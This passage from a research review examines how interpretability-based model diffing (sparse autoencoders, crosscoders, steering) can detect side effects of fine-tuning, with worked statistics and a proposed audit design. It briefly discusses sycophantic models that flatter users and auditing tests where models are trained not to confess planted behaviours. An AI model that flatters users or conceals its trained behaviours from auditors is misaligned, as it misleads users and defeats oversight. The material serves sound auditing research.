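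Planted behaviours that are harder to detect aren't necessarily more realistic. Nobody has measured how readable natural side effects typically are, so it isn't clear whether the 41.1% for directly trained models or the 5.6% for students of DPO teachers is the better guide to real fine-tunes. A tool that works on the hardest versions deserves more trust, but one that fails on them may still be useful.

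Comparing two models also seems more reliable than examining one alone. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, activation oracles and Logit Lens generally did better when they could use the difference from the base model, as long as the signal was above the noise. The weak results in AuditBench and the null result on natural behaviours both come from tools that don't use this difference, so they are only indirect evidence about model diffing. But Szablewski and colleagues found that even comparisons with the base model often failed.

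Diff Mining coped better than ADL with diluted data, but Kocher and colleagues compared them only on versions of one Qwen model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes. Qwen was also the model whose trace never quite disappeared in the earlier mixing experiment. They used only the Logit Lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. In many cases, mixing in web text made pornographic words more prominent in Diff Mining's results. This may itself be a small side effect, if the web text partly undid the chat training that had suppressed those words.

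Another reply is that many real fine-tunes are narrow. Companies train models on a single subject or style, and their data may be nearly as uniform as a researcher's planted documents. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public Llama 70B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright", all typical of R1's reasoning. For a model trained to have the personality of an enthusiastic mathematician, words for mathematics in several languages ranked highest. Both results show that training done for purposes other than testing can leave a readable trace. Neither reveals an unwanted change, and anyone who chatted with these models would notice the same things.

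### Which real fine-tunes the tests resemble

The existing tests cover some real situations reasonably well:

| Planted test | Real fine-tune it plausibly resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Undiluted training on one subject, as in most tests of ADL | An adapter trained on one company's documents or one kind of advice | Planted data repeats a few claims across thousands of documents |
| Training not to confess, as in AuditBench | A model that someone has deliberately tampered with | Nobody is trying to hide an ordinary side effect |
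| Integrated DPO | Preference training on data with an odd pattern in part of it | The researchers chose the pattern and made it strong enough to measure |
| Distilled students | A model trained on another model's replies, such as the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning | The researchers chose a teacher with a known odd behaviour |

The strongest results for ADL apply to the first row. An outside auditor who has the base model and suspects that a small fine-tune used bad medical advice has good reason to try ADL. Integrated DPO is probably the closest to the Olmo preference data, where a cluster of examples taught a model to write enthusiastically about characters killing fish. It is also among the hardest to read, so the high scores on undiluted models shouldn't be assumed to hold for ordinary preference training.

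None of these tests represents the sycophantic GPT-4o update well. OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to a combination of several changes. No single set of examples demonstrated the behaviour, and nobody had chosen it in advance. Planted behaviours are also a poor model for lost abilities, because planting adds a behaviour instead of removing an ability. Researchers don't need to plant anything to study lost abilities, since they can measure the damage with a benchmark, as the MNEME study did after unlearning.

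## What it takes to turn an internal difference into an established side effect

Suppose an auditor compares a medical chatbot with its base model and finds a latent labelled "praise for the user" that is much more active in the chatbot. The auditor suspects that medical training has made the model flatter people. That conclusion depends on five claims:

| Claim | Test | How the test can mislead |
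|---|---|---|
| The representations differ | Repeat the comparison with newly trained dictionaries | A rare but real change may not reappear |
| Fine-tuning caused the difference | Compare with a fine-tune that should not have this effect | The control may differ in other ways too |
| The label is right | Use the label to predict the latent's activity on new text | A vague label can pass an easy test |
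| The difference affects behaviour | Change the activations and read the replies | A strong push can produce behaviour the model never shows on its own |
| The behaviour occurs in use | Count it in both models' replies to realistic new prompts | The prompts may not include the situation that brings it out |

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is 33%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for single models. Its scale of six claims about a feature starts with the feature's presence in the activations and ends with an account of the computation that predicts the results of new experiments. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next.

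The last claim alone is enough to establish a change in behaviour. The internal evidence is useful because it can help an auditor decide what to count, and because a developer who wants to remove the flattery needs to know its cause.

### Latents that depend on the random seed

Fine-tuning changes most activations at least slightly, so it is easy to show that two models' activations differ. It is harder to show that a particular latent represents a particular change, because the latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed used in training.

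In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. However, the L1 penalty has a drawback for model diffing, because in crosscoders it makes concepts the base model already had look new.

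Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one as a reference and estimated how likely each of its latents is to reappear:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other autoencoders that contain a match for latent } i}{95}$$

A latent counts as a match if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their lower activity.

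A latent that doesn't reappear can still reflect something real. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67, so none of the latents match, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs on GPT-2 lay in largely the same region of activation space. An auditor could therefore check whether fine-tuning changed the activations within such a region, even if no single latent is reproducible.

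### Directions that rotate without changing function

A concept's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning while the model keeps using the concept in the same way. Suppose the base model represents refusal as (1, 0), and a later layer detects it by taking the dot product with (1, 0). After fine-tuning, the model represents refusal as (0.6, 0.8), and the later layer takes the dot product with (0.6, 0.8). The result is 1 in both cases. More generally, if training rotates the activation by a matrix $R$ and adjusts the next layer's weights $W$ to match, the layer computes the same thing as before:

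$$(W R^{\top})(R h) = W h$$

The two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A comparison that requires at least 0.7 for a match would report that the model had lost one concept and gained another. A crosscoder could represent this correctly as a shared latent with a different direction in each model, but its training might instead split the concept into two latents, each exclusive to one model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further validation.

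An auditor can check for rotation with the kind of linear map that Jiralerspong and Bricken used to convert directions between models. If steering each model with its own version of the direction has the same effect, the concept has probably rotated and is not new. The check can fail if the concept is rare in the text used to fit the map.

### Twenty real changes among 100,000 latents

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, fine-tuning has really changed 20 of them, and a test wrongly flags 1% of the unchanged ones. Even if the test finds all 20 real changes, the share of flagged latents that are real is

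$$\frac{20}{20 + 0.01 \times 99{,}980} \approx \frac{20}{1{,}020} \approx 2\%$$

The auditor would have to investigate about 51 latents to find one real change. For half the flagged latents to reflect real changes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.02%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known example of this problem. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where several components of the activations correlate with whether a film review is positive.

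False-discovery control can limit the share of findings that are due to chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used one version of it to select 129 of 512 latents from a small language model as relevant to sentiment. The target false-discovery rate was 10%, or about 13 false selections among the 129.

Such corrections don't remove changes that are real but irrelevant. Any fine-tune may alter formatting, length and vocabulary, and with millions of tokens even a tiny shift is statistically significant. In the flattery example, the auditor needs to know whether the latent changed more than it would have in a similar fine-tune that doesn't cause flattery.

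### Controls that should not show the effect

This requires a null comparison, which runs the same analysis on two models that should not differ in the respect tested. For the medical chatbot, a developer could train a second copy of the base model on the same questions, with the praise removed from the answers. Changes that appear in both fine-tunes come from the medical subject or from fine-tuning in general. The developer could also repeat the original fine-tune with a new seed and compare the two copies to see how many differences arise by chance.

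Seeing which latents the test flags repeatedly is more informative than comparing how many it flags. If the test flags 1,020 latents in the chatbot and 1,000 in the control, the excess of 20 could easily be noise, because two such counts would typically differ by about 45 through chance alone. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot three times and analyses all three versions with the same dictionary. If false alarms are independent, an unchanged latent has a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged every time, so among 100,000 latents the developer would expect 0.1 such false alarms, compared with 1,000 from a single run. In practice, some false alarms will recur because the training data pushes up the same irrelevant latents each time, but the control without praise should expose many of these.

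Several of the studies already described used a control of this kind. Bricken and colleagues repeated their analysis on a model without the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues, Syed, Vetter and colleagues, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained matching models on harmless answers. The *Delta-Crosscoder* study used only two identical copies of a model as its control, and the MNEME study had no comparable control. None of these controls measures how much two fine-tunes on the same data differ.

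An outside auditor who lacks the fine-tuning data could, as a rough substitute, compare several public fine-tunes of the same base model. If the praise latent rises in most of them, medical training is probably not the specific cause.

### Convincing labels for meaningless latents

Researchers usually score the labels a language model gives to latents by how well they predict where the latents are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score means that the latent represents something the model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, marked some tokens in passages, and had a language model decide whether the marks fitted the label.

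In many cases, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. They scored close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels scored well because even a random network usually gives each word a consistent starting vector, so a latent can respond to that word and get an accurate label. But the random models' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models' later layers responded to more varied text. A label such as "the word 'wonderful'" is therefore weaker evidence of a learned concept than "praise for the user", even if both have high scores.

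Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), finding concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 versus 0.72).

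These results show that the interpretability score alone is too weak a test, not that autoencoders learn nothing. Shi and colleagues point out that the restricted versions still learned their other parameters, and that some tests separate meaningful dictionaries from meaningless ones. In a study of chess models, dictionaries reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one.

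Human labels have the same problem. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most activated a given direction in BERT, an early language model. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. For one coordinate, annotators gave three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

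The auditor should therefore write the label down, then test it on a different collection that includes passages that almost fit it. For "praise for the user", these could be passages where a doctor praises a drug or a user praises the chatbot. If the latent is just as active on these, it represents praise in general, and the evidence for flattery is weaker.

The auditor should also check where the latent does not activate. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. If a dictionary divides a concept differently in two models, one model could appear to have lost part of the concept.

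### From activity to behaviour

A latent can be more active when a model behaves in a certain way, yet have no effect on that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked latents by a statistical measure of how their activity relates to the answer. Setting the top latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as setting the top latent to zero did.

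This example was chosen afterwards as an illustration, but the paper also proves that observation alone generally can't determine how steering affects a model's output. Suppose every activation in the data has the form $(t, 0)$. A model that computes $F = t + 5x$ from an activation $(t, x)$ gives the same outputs on this data as one that computes $F = t$. But if the auditor steers by adding $(0, 1)$, the first model's output rises by 5 and the second's stays the same.

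Someone with access to the weights can estimate the effect from the gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the activation. For a planned change $\Delta(h)$, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^{\top}\nabla F(h)\right]$$

where the average is over prompts and $F$ is the model's score for a particular answer. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the score in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from a linear fit to the latents' activity were right in only 17% to 35%. An auditor could use gradients to sort a thousand flagged latents cheaply, but only after choosing an answer to score, such as a flattering reply. This helps with checking a suspicion more than with forming one.

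The auditor should then test the best candidates by changing the activations. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a behaviour $B$ disappears without a set of latents $S$, and how far the effect is limited to that behaviour:

$$\mathrm{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M} \qquad \mathrm{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}$$

Here $M$ is the rate of the behaviour and $s$ is the change in a behaviour's rate when the auditor removes $S$. The sum includes $B$ and a set of other behaviours. Suppose the chatbot flatters users in 40% of its replies, and in 30% without the praise latent. The necessity is 0.25. If removing the latent also changes the rates of refusals and factual errors by 5 points each, the specificity is 10/20, or 0.5. The auditor should repeat the test with random latents of similar activity. If removing those reduces flattery just as much,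 the praise latent has no special role.

A single latent can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the prompts lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one refusal latent raised it to 93%. The researchers did not broadly test what else the suppression changed, so its specificity is unknown.

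A latent may be relevant even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that several parts of a network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so the others can compensate when one is removed.

Steering at unnatural strengths can give misleading evidence of a side effect. If the praise latent's activity is between 0 and 3 in the chatbot's ordinary replies, an auditor who steers with a strength of 20 may get extravagant flattery that no user would see. This shows that the direction can produce flattery, but it may have been able to do so before fine-tuning.

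Strong steering can damage the model's output in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which stronger steering made language models worse at following instructions, whichever method the researchers used. In another study of steering, this time in image generators, removing a concept pushed at least 44.7% of activations outside their normal range of sizes and left visible flaws in 43.1% to 61% of the images. Unmodified generators produced such flaws in 1% or 2% of images.

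A fairer test is to run both models on the same text, replace the latent's activity in the chatbot with its activity in the base model, and see whether flattery decreases. This measures the effect of the change fine-tuning made. The test can still miss an effect that depends on several latents changing together.

The final check is to let both models answer realistic prompts with no intervention. The prompts should be new, because an auditor who tests a hypothesis on the prompts that suggested it will tend to overestimate the effect. The person or model grading the replies should not know which model wrote them. If flattery is no more common in the chatbot's replies than in the other model's, the auditor has found an internal difference but has not shown a side effect in the situations tested.

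### Side effects that nobody found

False alarms waste time, but further tests can expose them. Missed side effects are a harder problem because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. The share of side effects that a method detects is

$$\frac{\text{real side effects found}}{\text{all real side effects}}$$

and for an ordinary fine-tune nobody knows the denominator. If an audit confirms 12 side effects, it has found 80% of them if there are 15 and 6% if there are 200. This problem affects internal comparisons as much as comparisons of outputs.

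Artificial data lets researchers measure what fraction of the features an autoencoder recovers, because they know the full set. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 invented features, whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 examples to 1 in 16. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with as many latents as there were features. All four explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the rare features.

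A rare concept may also be absent from the text used to compare the models. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice only when someone mentions a particular drug, and the drug's name appears once per million tokens. A comparison that uses 50,000 tokens, like the Activation Difference Lens, has about a 5% chance of including the name. With 200 million tokens, the name would appear about 200 times, but a dictionary of limited size might still not represent it.

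Precautions against false alarms can make rare side effects easier to miss. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which don't reappear with every seed, are active less often, so an auditor who keeps only the stable ones will discard many rarely active latents. The unstable latents have little effect on GPT-2's average predictions, but a latent could hardly affect the average and still matter a lot in a few dangerous conversations.

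A developer can get a rough estimate of the number of missed side effects by mixing several planted behaviours of different frequencies into the data for a real fine-tune and seeing how many an auditor finds. The result applies mainly to side effects that resemble the planted ones, and planted behaviours may be unrealistic.

The other way is to compare the results of two methods, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If an internal comparison finds 20 real side effects, an output comparison finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

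$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The two methods have found 25 side effects between them, so about five remain undetected. This assumes that being found by one method doesn't make a side effect more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both methods probably miss the same rare ones, so more than five are likely to remain.

### A design for a fair test

Barez and colleagues recommend fixing the success criteria first, including simple baselines, repeating the analysis with different seeds and reporting failures. A test of whether internal comparisons can discover side effects could apply these recommendations as follows:

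1. **Choose ordinary fine-tunes.** The organisers pick 20 open models that developers fine-tuned for their own purposes and whose training data is public. The selection includes preference training, unlearning and adaptation to specialised fields, and the organisers make it without knowing the side effects. They also retrain several of the models with new seeds, to create pairs of fine-tunes that should hardly differ.
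2. **Give each method equal effort.** Three groups use the same auditing agent, with the same time, money and number of queries. The first group can compare activations as well as replies. The second has only the replies and uses an established output comparison, such as the one by Kempf and colleagues. The third gets only a short description of the training data. None of the groups knows which pairs are the retrained copies.
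3. **Fix the hypotheses in advance.** Each group submits up to ten predictions per pair, stating the behaviour, the kind of prompt, the direction of the change and its minimum size. One prediction might be that the medical chatbot agrees with patients' mistaken self-diagnoses at least 5 percentage points more often than its base model.
4. **Test behaviour on new prompts.** People who haven't seen any internal results write prompts for the predicted situations, and graders score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A separate random sample of realistic prompts shows how common each confirmed behaviour is in ordinary use.
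5. **Report everything.** The organisers publish every prediction, including those that failed, along with the number of false alarms on the retrained pairs.

The behavioural tests would be the largest part of the work. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 700 prompts per model. Twenty models and three groups could produce 600 predictions, and testing each prediction on two models would take 840,000 replies, not counting the retrained pairs. Correcting for the number of predictions would require even more replies, although groups that made the same prediction could share a test.

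The retrained pairs need behavioural tests too, because two models fine-tuned on the same data can behave differently by chance. A predicted difference between them is a false alarm only if it doesn't appear in their responses to the new prompts.

Nobody would have a complete list of side effects, so the organisers could combine the confirmed ones from every group and add any that existing benchmarks reveal. This list would leave out side effects that everyone missed, so each group's share of it would overstate the fraction of all side effects that the group had found, but the groups' results would still be comparable. The group with activations would justify its extra access and computation only if it found confirmed side effects that the group with only the replies had missed.
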